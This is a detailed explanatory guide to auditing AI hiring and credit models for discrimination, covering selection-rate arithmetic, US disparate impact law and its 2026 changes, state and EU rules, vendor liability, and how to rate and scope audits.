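# Auditing AI models and datasets for bias and legal problems

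## What an AI audit is and what it looks for

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system, or a dataset behind one, against stated criteria, with recorded findings. Organisations use audits to find out whether a system treats some groups of people worse than others, whether it breaks the law, and what they would have to change.

A company that gets several thousand job applications a month might buy a model to sort them. The model scores each résumé, and recruiters read only the highest-scoring ones. The company is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The vendor that built the model advertises a high accuracy figure. Nobody at the company knows whether the model screens out women, older people or members of some ethnic group more often than others, or whether such a gap would be lawful.

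Burrows (2026) writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that many American workers now apply for jobs through screeners of this kind, which can reject qualified people for reasons even the employer can't explain. Burrows once chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces federal law against job discrimination. She thinks the question behind the Civil Rights Act of 1964 still applies to any screening device: does it measure what the job requires?

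### Audits, assessments and accuracy tests

People use the word "audit" loosely. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) screened 4,259 documents on AI auditing and studied the 58 that looked beyond the model to the system around it. Fewer than half of the 58 used the term "auditor", and most of those gave no indication of the auditor's position or qualifications. Aviation is much stricter, requiring an independent outside auditor, a traceable process that follows a standard, and tests at the same level as the fault, so that a fault of the whole system calls for a test of the whole system. Many so-called AI audits lack the independence, and some lack the other two as well. Anyone who receives a document titled "audit" should therefore check what the criteria were, who did the work and what exactly they tested.

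A risk assessment is a judgement, made before or during use, of what harm a system could do, to whom, how likely the harm is and how serious. The hiring company might judge that its model could shut disabled applicants out of work, and that this harm would be serious. That judgement is a reason to test the model, but it is not yet a finding, because nobody has measured anything. In several of the procedures that Davis and colleagues reviewed, auditors begin with a risk assessment and use it to decide which parts of the system to test.

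An impact assessment is a written account of how a planned system will probably affect people and of the measures meant to limit the harm. European data protection law requires one for some uses of personal data. Galdon Clavell's (2023) *Checklist for AI Auditing*, commissioned by the European Data Protection Board, has the auditor record whether such an assessment exists and, if not, why not. The assessment is therefore one piece of evidence among others in the audit. Galdon Clavell concedes that an audit starts from an existing system and so does not prompt anyone to ask whether the system should exist. An early impact assessment can raise that question while the system is still easy to abandon.

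A routine accuracy test measures the share of cases that a model gets right, and a high overall figure can hide poor accuracy for a smaller group. Suppose a model assesses 1,000 applicants, 900 from a majority group and 100 from a minority. If it is right about 95 percent of the majority (855 people) and 65 percent of the minority (65 people), its overall accuracy is 92 percent (920 people). Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, gives the example of a credit model that maximises a lender's profit while denying loans to creditworthy minority applicants, because its training data reflect redlining, the old practice of refusing to lend in minority neighbourhoods.

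Accuracy has a second problem, which remains even when the figure is broken down by group. A prediction usually counts as correct if it matches the record. If the record consists of past managers' hiring decisions, a model can score well by reproducing their prejudices.

### What the auditor examines

An audit can examine the dataset, the model or the whole decision process. In the hiring case, the dataset is the past applications and outcomes that the vendor used to train the model. An auditor would check who is missing from it, how people labelled the outcomes and whether the vendor had the right to use it. The model is the trained scoring rule, and an auditor can test it by feeding it résumés and comparing scores. The decision process runs from when an application arrives to when somebody acts on it. It includes the cut-off score the company chose, what recruiters see on their screens,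 whether they ever overrule the model and whether a rejected applicant can ask for a review.

Two companies can use the same model and get different outcomes. Suppose one interviews the top half of applicants and the other only the top 5%. If women cluster in the middle of the score range, the first company may show almost no gap between the sexes in who gets an interview, and the second a large one. Galdon Clavell therefore wants the auditor to map how the model, the surrounding technology and human decisions fit together, and to have the developers correct the map, before any testing starts.

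Most measurement still covers only the model. Davis and colleagues cite a count in which more than 57 percent of the available measures for responsible AI targeted the model and 3 percent the full system. They also describe auditors of skin cancer software who claimed to assess whole systems but reported only the model's error statistics. I think this emphasis is backwards for a deployer, because the process is the part it controls. A buyer cannot retrain a vendor's model but can change a cut-off right away.

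### Who carries out the audit

Internal auditors work for the vendor or the deployer. They can see the code and data, question the colleagues who made the design choices, and warn of problems before launch. But their careers depend on the people whose product they are judging.

An outside auditor is more independent, though the client pays the bill and usually negotiates the scope. The auditor's access depends on the contract with the client and, if the client bought the model, may also depend on a contract with the vendor. Davis and colleagues describe an ethics audit at the drug company AstraZeneca, where reliance on outside partners for training data and models limited what both the company and its auditors could inspect. It would be wise for the hiring company to settle questions of access before it signs. Buyers can also use audit reports to compare vendors, which Galdon Clavell counts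 among the main uses of audits.

Journalists, academics and campaign groups also audit systems without the developer's invitation, which Galdon Clavell calls adversarial auditing. They collect results from public websites, interview users, ask users to donate their data, or create fake profiles that differ in a single trait and compare the results. To test a résumé screener, for example, they could submit the same résumé under a man's name and a woman's. These auditors see only the outputs for the inputs they try, but they are independent of the developer. Galdon Clavell recommends an adversarial audit of high-risk systems after launch, even if they have already had a cooperative one, partly to check that the developers' information was complete.

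Unlike outsiders, the deployer knows whom it rejected. It can therefore count its decisions by group without access to the model, provided it has or can obtain data on applicants' sex, race and so on.

### Two kinds of discrimination

An auditor who finds a gap between groups needs to know what kind of discrimination it might be. US law distinguishes two kinds. Both concern protected groups, which are groups of people who share a trait on which the law forbids discrimination, such as race, sex, age or disability.

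Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait. For example, a model might take sex as an input and give women lower scores because of it. The trait need not be the only reason. Andrea Lucas, the EEOC's current chair, said in NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026) that an employer acts unlawfully if race or sex even partly motivates a decision. She was talking about employers who favour minorities or women to meet diversity targets, so the principle also limits how a company may correct a gap between groups.

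Disparate impact occurs when a practice that is neutral on its face disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. European law has a similar concept, indirect discrimination. The standard example is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. Duke Power had opened its better jobs to Black workers, but only to those with a high school diploma or passing test scores. Black applicants disproportionately lacked these qualifications, and the work did not require them. Congress wrote the doctrine into statute in 1991 (*DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, from SHRM, an American association of personnel managers).

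Deleting the "sex" column does not settle either question, because other columns can act as proxies that stand in for it, as a postcode can for race. Equal final rates are also weak evidence of equal treatment. Ferrara points out that a model may penalise a group on one feature and favour it on another, so that the two effects cancel out and the final rates look equal, while individuals in that group still face a different standard from everyone else.

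### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The basic arithmetic of disparate impact is short. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who get the favourable outcome. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest one. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply to the hiring company, and the model advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women:

- men's selection rate: 50 ÷ 100 = 0.50
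- women's selection rate: 40 ÷ 100 = 0.40
- women's impact ratio: 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80

The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (EEOC, 1978) provide a threshold for judging the result, called the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, and a ratio above it as no such evidence. Adverse impact is a disparity large enough, and unlikely enough to be due to chance, to call for scrutiny. The women's ratio of 0.80 is exactly four-fifths, so the rule does not flag it. If the model had advanced 39 women, the ratio would have been 0.78 and the rule would have flagged it.

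The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb that helped agencies choose which cases to look into, not the legal test for discrimination. The EEOC wrote exceptions into it in both directions. A ratio under 0.8 may mean little when the numbers are small. If 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women advance, the ratio is 0.6, but one more woman would raise it to 0.8. A ratio over 0.8 may still amount to adverse impact when the difference is both statistically and practically significant. If 50 percent of 100,000 men and 42 percent of 100,000 women advance, the ratio is 0.84, but 8,000 fewer women than men get through, and chance cannot plausibly explain the difference. Ferrara criticizes fixed cut-offs in general for raising false alarms in small groups and missing real disparities in large ones. Auditors therefore use significance tests alongside the ratio.

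Under the guidelines, an employer could still defend a procedure with a clear adverse impact by validating it, for instance with data showing that scores predict job performance. Where two procedures served about equally well, the employer was to use the one with the smaller adverse impact.

In December 2026 the EEOC approved a final rule rescinding the guidelines, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). Liability for disparate impact under the Civil Rights Act remains, as TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* points out. Impact ratios also remain useful to auditors, because calculating them doesn't depend on whether a federal agency endorses the threshold.

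### How the practice developed

AI auditing borrowed much of its method from older work on human decisions. Auditors learned to count outcomes by group from the 1978 guidelines, which the EEOC adopted with the Justice Department and other agencies to cover things like written tests and height requirements. Social scientists contributed the field experiment, which adversarial auditors now run with fake profiles. In the original experiments, the researchers sent out matched applicants, alike in everything relevant except race or sex, and compared the replies. In the best-known study using written applications, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Those with white-sounding names drew about 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding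 names.

AI audits became widely known through work published between 2018 and 2020. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. Error rates reached about 35 percent for darker-skinned women but stayed below 1 percent for lighter-skinned men. Those programs have long since been replaced, but auditors still report errors for combinations of traits instead of for sex and skin colour separately. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, set out a procedure for companies to audit their own systems before launch.

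Lawmakers followed. In 2021, for example, New York City passed a law requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools. Research has grown too, but much of it still proposes ways of auditing instead of applying existing ones. This was true of about two-thirds of the 58 documents that Davis and colleagues studied.

### The order of work

Procedures differ in their details, but for the hiring company a sensible sequence would run as follows.

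1. Establish which laws apply, given where the applicants live and what the model decides. The answer supplies the criteria for the audit.
2. Rate the risks and set the scope: which groups, which parts of the process, what access to the vendor's records. Galdon Clavell starts here with a model card, a short document on the model's purpose, training data and known results.
3. Examine the data for missing groups, unreliable labels, proxies and material that the vendor had no right to use.
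4. Test the model and the decisions that follow from it, group by group.
5. Fix what the tests turn up, by changing, restricting or withdrawing the system, and test again to see whether the fix worked.
6. Write up the findings and set the date and the measures for the next audit. Galdon Clavell wants a full internal report and a public one, and would have the public one include the plan for follow-up.

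## Establishing which discrimination laws apply

An audit takes its criteria from the law, and which law applies depends on what the model decides, where the affected people live and which trait is at issue. For the hiring company, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Separate federal statutes cover disability and, for people aged 40 and over, age. A lender has to check the Equal Credit Opportunity Act instead, and a mortgage lender also has to check the Fair Housing Act. State law applies in addition to these federal statutes, and a company that screens applicants in the European Union needs to know European law.

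It helps to start by listing the decisions and places involved, with the laws that apply to each. In the United States, that list needed revising in 2026 because federal agencies largely abandoned disparate impact, while Congress left the employment statute unchanged.

### The three steps of a disparate impact claim

Opponents and defenders of disparate impact agree that a claim proceeds in court in three steps. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out these steps in an opinion from the Justice Department unit that advises the executive branch on law. The National Women's Law Center, an advocacy group, also sets them out in its rebuttal, *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"* (2026).

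The worker must show that a particular employment practice causes a significant disparity. An imbalance in the workforce is not enough. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery showed that nonwhite workers held most of the cannery jobs and white workers held most of the better jobs. The Supreme Court required them to show which hiring practice had caused the difference.

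The audit evidence for this step is a count of outcomes at each stage. Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to the hiring company. The model advances 500 men and 350 women, and recruiters then hire 50 of those men and 42 of those women:

- at the model stage, the women's impact ratio is 0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.70
- over the whole process, it is 0.042 ÷ 0.050 = 0.84

The Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that a fair final result does not excuse a discriminatory step in the selection process. The 150 extra women whom the model turned down can therefore still challenge the model. An auditor who looked only at hires might miss this problem, because the ratio for hires is above four-fifths. Title VII also lets a worker challenge the whole process as one practice if its parts can't be separated for analysis. An employer that can't tell what its model contributed may therefore have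 to defend the whole process.

**The employer justifies the practice.** If the worker succeeds, the employer must show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Title VII defines neither phrase. The usual evidence is a validation study, and the 1978 guidelines recognised three kinds:

- Criterion-related validity: scores go with some measure of work, for instance when higher-scoring hires get better performance reviews.
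- Content validity: the test samples the job itself, as a typing test does for a typist.
- Construct validity: the test measures a trait, such as reasoning ability, that matters for doing the job well.

A vendor's accuracy figure often fits none of these, because it may only measure how well the model imitates past recruiters. The auditor should ask what outcome the vendor validated the scores against, for which job, and on whose employees. Even a good validation study lacks performance data on rejected applicants, since only people who got the job have performance reviews.

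**The worker shows a better alternative.** Even if the employer passes the second step, the worker wins by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that would meet the employer's needs with a smaller disparity.

Such alternatives are easy to generate with software. Suppose the vendor retrains the model without a variable for gaps in employment. The women's impact ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.86, and the share of hires with good reviews after a year falls from 62 to 61 percent. The worker's lawyer would argue that the second model is just as good, while the employer's lawyer would argue that losing one percentage point costs money. An auditor can record which versions the team tried, how each performed and why the team chose the one it did, but can't decide which lawyer is right.

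### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against disparate impact liability. The Justice Department and the EEOC then dropped the theory from their civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Office of Legal Counsel whether Title VII's disparate impact provisions, as the EEOC interpreted them, were constitutional. The Office answered on 9 June that they were not.

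The Office of Legal Counsel argues that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment but has never guaranteed equal results, and that an employer that can be sued over unequal results has a reason to adjust its decisions based on race. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven gave firefighters a promotion exam, white candidates did better than others, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact suit. The Supreme Court held that this was unlawful discrimination because the city lacked a strong basis for thinking it would have lost such a suit. The Office reasons that employers are under this pressure all the time, since almost every job requirement disadvantages some groups more than others, and that the government may not push them into discrimination that the Constitution forbids the government to practise.

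The Office's opinion keeps disparate impact liability but treats it as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination. It borrows this approach from *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court limited a provision of the Voting Rights Act to cases with a strong inference of intent. The opinion is somewhat narrower than some press coverage suggested, which reported that the Office had declared disparate impact liability unconstitutional outright. The new reading would change each of the three steps.

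| Step | The usual reading | The Office's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The worker links a significant disparity to a particular practice | The same, with strict proof of causation at every stage of the case |
| Justification | The employer proves the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity | The practice need only be rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose |
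| Alternative | Needed only if the employer has justified the practice | Needed in every case, and it must work equally well, counting cost |

The second row matters most to an auditor. The Office presumes that aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores are job related, and it regards the validation rules in the 1978 guidelines as an unlawful burden. It counted 34 "essential" items of documentation for a criterion-related study alone. It is less clear whether the Office would presume that a résumé score is job related, because an employer can easily explain why it gives a mechanic a mechanical aptitude test but may not know why a model ranked one mechanic above another.

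NWLC replies that the Office misdescribes the law, which has never imposed liability for a statistical gap alone, because the employer can defend any practice that serves the job. The group also objects to the Office's use of precedent. *Griggs*, which founded the doctrine, established liability for practices "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". *Callais* was about voting. Congress rejected part of *Wards Cove* in 1991, when it put the burden of proving business necessity back on employers.

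The critics have the better case on the wording of the statute. "Business necessity" is an odd phrase for something merely convenient, and a Congress that wanted such a weak standard had little reason to overturn *Wards Cove*. The lower courts in *Griggs* had found no discriminatory intent, which the Office has to explain away by pointing to a serious risk of it. The government's position on the constitutional question is stronger than its critics allow. The Supreme Court expressly left that question open in *Ricci*, and it has since decided *Callais*. The law firm Crowell & Moring predicts in a note to clients, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), that defendants will raise the Office's arguments in court.

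### Whom the opinion binds

The opinion guides federal agencies. It does not bind judges, amend Title VII or stop a worker from suing, as the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory explains in *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional*. A worker must still file a charge with the EEOC before suing, but can go to court even if the agency declines to pursue it. States can also enforce their own laws. NWLC cites *Rise Economy v. Vought*, a March 2026 case in which a federal court in California rejected the Office's reading of a different statute.

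The June opinion also doesn't cover age or disability. The Office expressly leaves age claims aside because the Constitution treats age differently from race. Disability has its own statute, which restricts tests that screen out disabled people. An employer that stopped testing for age and disability bias because of the opinion would have misread it.

The EEOC rescinded the guidelines in December, by a vote of 2 to 1 according to TrustList, so employers no longer have the federal government's checklist for validation studies. They still have to justify a practice in court, and a conventional validation study is about the best evidence they can offer.

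Some companies seem to have concluded otherwise. Labour economists told Bloomberg Government that fewer new clients had asked them for broad audits in recent years. Stefanie Camfield, a lawyer who advises employers, warned in the same article that many decisions made now are unlikely to reach court before the president's term ends. The next administration could enforce the law quite differently.

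### Credit and Regulation B

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other traits. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B. Until 2026 Regulation B recognised disparate impact, which it called the "effects test". The bureau removed the test in a final rule that was published on 22 April and took effect on 21 July. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* describes the change as clarifying what the statute requires.

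The bureau bases its case on the text of the credit statute, which bars discrimination "on the basis of" listed traits but lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court relied on in employment and housing cases. The old regulation cited legislative history suggesting that Congress meant the effects test to apply to credit as well. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* called the rule a historic retreat from nearly 50 years of enforcement. The National Consumer Law Center, which supports consumers' lawyers and opposes the rule, reported that a suit in the federal court for the District of Columbia seeks to vacate it. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading.

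The rule has more legal weight than the June opinion because it is a regulation, and the credit statute protects lenders that follow the bureau's rules in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. Title VII has a similar defence, but only for reliance on a written opinion of the EEOC, so relying on the Justice Department's opinion doesn't qualify.

Even so, a lender can't simply stop testing. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists what survives:

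- Disparate treatment remains unlawful.
- So does a neutral criterion that a lender designs or applies as a deliberate proxy. A lender may not use postcodes in order to avoid Black borrowers, for example.
- The Fair Housing Act may still impose disparate impact liability, which matters for mortgages.
- State fair lending laws may do so for other credit. American Banker names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules.

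Suppose a lender's model approves 60 percent of white applicants and 42 percent of Black applicants for car loans, a ratio of 0.70. Under the new Regulation B, that gap alone does not violate any federal credit rule. It is still a reason to find out which variables produce the gap and why someone chose them, because the answer may show whether a variable is a lawful criterion or a deliberate proxy for race. If the same model priced mortgages, the gap could support a claim under the Fair Housing Act.

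### Colorado, California and Illinois

Colorado's AI Act of 2024, the most ambitious of the state laws, would have required companies that use AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and to complete regular impact assessments. Businesses objected to the cost, and legislators postponed the start date, then repealed the Act in May 2026 before its main duties had begun. The narrower law that replaced it mainly requires companies to tell people about automated decisions and give them ways to contest the results. It does not require impact assessments. Colorado's ordinary anti-discrimination law still applies to decisions made by a model, so employers there can still be liable if those decisions discriminate.

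California's Civil Rights Council, which writes the rules under the state's employment discrimination law, adopted regulations on automated decision systems that took effect on 1 October 2025. The regulations confirm that an employer can break the law by using such a system, through either disparate treatment or disparate impact. They also require employers to keep the data from these systems for four years.

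The California regulations make bias testing relevant to a lawsuit, though they don't require anyone to carry out an audit. A court may consider whether the employer tested for bias, the quality, recency and scope of the testing, what it found, and what the employer did about it. An employer that never tested can expect the other side to bring that up, and a single test from three years and two software versions ago helps only slightly.

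An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars employers from using AI in hiring, promotion, discipline and similar decisions if the effect is to discriminate against a protected group, and from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. Employers must also notify workers that they use AI for these purposes. The statute doesn't require an audit, but an employer can't know whether its AI has a discriminatory effect if it has never compared outcomes by group. It is also easy to check whether a model's inputs include zip codes.

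New York City requires a yearly bias audit for some hiring tools. A company that recruits nationally will usually find it simpler to audit everywhere to the strictest standard it faces than to test separately for each state.

### The European Union

European discrimination law applies to AI without a special statute. EU directives prohibit indirect discrimination, the counterpart of disparate impact, unless the employer can show a legitimate aim and means that are appropriate and necessary. This test is stricter than the "convenient or helpful" test that the Office of Legal Counsel proposes. The directives contain no four-fifths rule, so an auditor who reports only whether the ratio of selection rates exceeds 0.8 has not established whether a system complies with them.

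The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that select job applicants or assess individuals' creditworthiness. Most of the duties fall on the "provider", the Act's term for the company that develops a system or markets it under its own name. The Act can also apply to companies outside the EU if people use their systems' output in the EU.

Article 10 of the Act requires the provider to examine its training, validation and testing data for biases that could harm health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and to take suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. This duty applies especially to feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs. If a hiring model rejects older applicants, the company will collect few performance reviews for older workers, and a later model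 trained on those reviews will have little data about them. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

Deployers have lighter duties than providers. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. If they control the input data, they must make sure the data suit the system's purpose. A deployer that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or modifies it substantially, also takes on the provider's duties.

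These high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. An amending regulation has postponed them:

- to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring and credit scoring
- to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices

The delay gives companies more time to complete the Act's paperwork, but not to stop discriminating, because the directives are already in force.

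The same amendment dealt with an old difficulty for auditors. To find out whether a model disadvantages an ethnic group, somebody has to know who belongs to it. But European data protection law generally prohibits the processing of "special categories" of personal data, among them ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. The original AI Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. New Article 4a takes over that exception and extends it, under conditions, to deployers and to other AI systems. The conditions are demanding:

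- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits prevent reuse of the data, and strong security and privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes, protect them.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- Nobody passes the data to other parties.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes first.
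- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have worked.

An auditor should write that last explanation before collecting any data, because one written afterwards will convince few regulators. If an outside firm does the testing, the contract should also address the ban on passing data to others. Sex and age are not special categories, so a company can compare men with women, or older with younger applicants, under ordinary data protection rules. Article 4a permits the use of special category data but does not oblige applicants to reveal their religion, so a company that asks will have to handle many missing answers.

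### Vendor or deployer

An employer is responsible for how it selects people, whoever wrote the software. A vendor's assurance of fairness is no defence to a disparate impact claim under Title VII. Two lawsuits in California test whether the vendor can be liable too.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications. Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression, had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform without success. One rejection came at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. Workday argued that it only supplied software and that its customers made the decisions.

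In July 2024 a federal judge let the disparate impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Mobley alleged that the software recommends some candidates and rejects others, which would mean the employers had delegated to Workday part of the hiring work they used to do themselves. The judge dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency. In May 2025 the judge allowed the age claim to go forward as a collective action, which lets other applicants aged 40 and over join. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, and Workday denies that it does.

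The June opinion leaves out age, so the Office's constitutional argument doesn't apply to the age claim. The claim has got this far even though two federal appeals courts elsewhere in the country have held that the disparate impact provision of the age discrimination statute protects employees but not job applicants. A higher court might agree with them.

*Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in a California state court in January 2026, is based on consumer reporting law rather than discrimination law. Eightfold sells software that scores how well applicants match a job. The plaintiffs argue that such a score is a consumer report, like a credit report, under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar state law. If so, applicants would be entitled to know about the report, see it and dispute errors in it. Eightfold denies the allegations. The plaintiffs need no statistics about groups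 for this claim, so good impact ratios would not help the vendor, and an audit limited to selection rates would miss this legal risk.

The two cases give the hiring company's vendor a legal interest of its own. A vendor that fears being sued as an agent may test its product more carefully, but it may also become reluctant to share the results. The contract should therefore require the vendor to hand over test results, version histories and the data needed for a count by group. It should also settle who pays if a court finds against both companies.

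### The legal risk of the audit itself

An audit creates a record that an opponent in a lawsuit may obtain. For example, an auditor might report the model's impact ratio of 0.70 and add that removing the employment-gap variable would raise it to 0.86 with almost no downside. If the company files the report and changes nothing, a rejected applicant who sues a year later could obtain the report and use it to support the first step of the claim and most of the third.

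Ignoring a clear warning about a disparity could also change the kind of claim a company faces, from disparate impact to intentional discrimination. Knowing about a disparity doesn't by itself prove intent, because the Supreme Court held in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979) that intent means acting because of an effect, not merely in spite of it. But a jury may doubt that the company's motives were innocent if it ignored the warning. Under Title VII, a worker who proves only disparate impact can recover things like lost pay, while a worker who proves intentional discrimination can also seek compensatory and punitive damages.

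Avoiding bias tests is a poor strategy for most employers, though some lawyers consider it safer. An applicant who sues can have an expert calculate the selection rates from the company's records, and in California the absence of testing can count against the employer. Dubravka Tosic, a labour economist who analyses data for discrimination cases, told Bloomberg Government that the way to fight a suit is "with documentation and data".

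Companies often try to protect an audit by having a lawyer commission it. In the United States, attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get legal advice, and the work-product rule covers material prepared because of expected litigation. Both have limits:

- Privilege never covers the underlying facts. A lawyer's memo about the impact ratio may stay secret, but the applications and decisions behind the ratio do not.
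- A routine audit that the company would have carried out anyway for business reasons may get no protection, even with a lawyer's name on the cover.
- A company that publishes an audit, or gives it to customers, can't treat the same document as confidential.
- A company that uses an audit to defend itself usually has to disclose the rest of the work on the same subject.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives lenders an additional privilege for "self-tests". If a test shows that a violation probably occurred, the lender must take corrective action or lose the privilege. The privilege covers only tests that produce new information, such as sending in matched pairs of pretend borrowers. Most audits of credit models do not qualify because they are statistical analyses of the lender's existing loan files.

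The hiring company should therefore assume that a court will read the findings. It can ask its lawyer for confidential advice on what a gap means legally and keep that advice separate from the measurements. Before the first test, it should name a person with the authority and the budget to act on the results. For each finding, it should then keep a dated record of what it decided, who decided it and why. If the company keeps a model with a ratio of 0.70 because every alternative it tried picked noticeably worse employees, that record may become its best evidence.

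## Rating the risks and setting the audit's scope

A full audit takes weeks and requires collecting data, so most organisations can't audit every AI system they use. They need to list their systems and rate the harm each could do, so that they can start with those that could do the most. Before anyone sees results for a system, they should decide what the auditor will measure and what result would count as a failure.

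### Listing the systems in use

The list covers systems the organisation bought as well as those it built. Purchasing records include most of the bought ones, but not the AI features that vendors add to software the organisation already has, or the chatbots that employees use on their own accounts. Somebody therefore has to ask each department which tools its staff use to sort, score or summarise information about other people.

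Galdon Clavell would audit systems that make decisions about people whether they use machine learning or conventional programming, and the list should include both kinds. A fixed rule that rejects anyone with a year's gap in employment can shut out as many mothers as a trained model can. One product may also contain several systems. An applicant-tracking platform might have one model that extracts facts from résumés and another that ranks the résumés, and each model needs its own entry.

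A usable entry takes only a few lines:

- the system's name, version and supplier
- the person in the organisation who answers for it
- the decision that depends on its output, and who makes that decision
- the people it affects, and roughly how many a year
- the personal data it uses

The version matters because a vendor can update a hosted model overnight, and last year's test results may then describe a model that nobody uses any more.

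### Rating each system

A rating has four parts: how severe the harm would be for one person, how likely it is, how many people it would affect, and how reversible it is, meaning whether anyone would notice it in time to undo it. Suppose the hiring company rates its résumé screener alongside a tool that writes up internal meetings. About 36,000 people apply in a year, and 400 employees attend the meetings.

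| | Résumé screener | Meeting summariser |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | High: a qualified person loses the chance of a job | Low: the notes contain a mistake |
| Likelihood | Unknown until someone tests it | High: most summaries get some detail wrong |
| People affected | 36,000 a year | 400 a year |
| Reversibility | Low: rejected applicants rarely learn why, and somebody else gets the job | High: people who attended can correct the notes |
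| Decision | Full audit | Short check |

The short check might compare twenty summaries with the recordings, including meetings where people spoke with different accents. But the low rating depends on how the company uses the tool. If recruiters start using it to write up job interviews, or managers rely on it in performance reviews, somebody could lose a job or a promotion because of a mistake, and the company should rate the tool again.

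Many organisations rate a risk with a single number, which they get by scoring severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two. A committee might score the screener 4 for severity and 2 for likelihood, a rating of 8. It chose the low likelihood score because the vendor's brochure mentions bias testing. If the meeting summariser scores 2 for severity and 5 for likelihood, its rating is 10, so the company would audit the summariser first.

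The scores mislead because they are only rankings. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but nothing makes it exactly twice as bad. Suppose that wrongly losing an interview costs an applicant €1,000 on average and happens to 5 percent of applicants, while bad notes waste €10 of an employee's time and affect 90 percent of employees:

- screener: 0.05 × €1,000 = €50 per applicant, or €1.8 million for 36,000 applicants
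- summariser: 0.90 × €10 = €9 per employee, or €3,600 for 400 employees

On these invented figures, the screener does 500 times as much harm but has the lower score. Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) showed that such grids can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. They do worst when the severe harms are also the rare ones.

The likelihood rating is also a guess until the audit is done, so a low rating isn't a good reason to skip the audit. It is safer to fully audit any system that influences who gets a job, a loan, a home, medical care or a public benefit, whatever its likelihood rating, and any system that the law classes as high-risk. The company can then use the four ratings to decide which of these systems to audit first.

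### Writing the scope

The scope should name a particular decision, such as which applicants recruiters see, so that an auditor can count the outcomes. "Hiring" is too broad because it covers several decisions whose effects may cancel out. The scope should also include any choices people make just before or after the model's decision, such as setting the cut-off score.

The next step is to decide which groups the audit will cover. The *AI Bias and Fairness Guidebook*, written for state agencies by the Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics, has the agency list each protected trait and note whether the data contain it, whether it could affect outcomes and whether it needs testing. Traits missing from the data still belong on the list. Otherwise an audit can omit disability, which many applicants don't disclose, without anyone having decided to do so.

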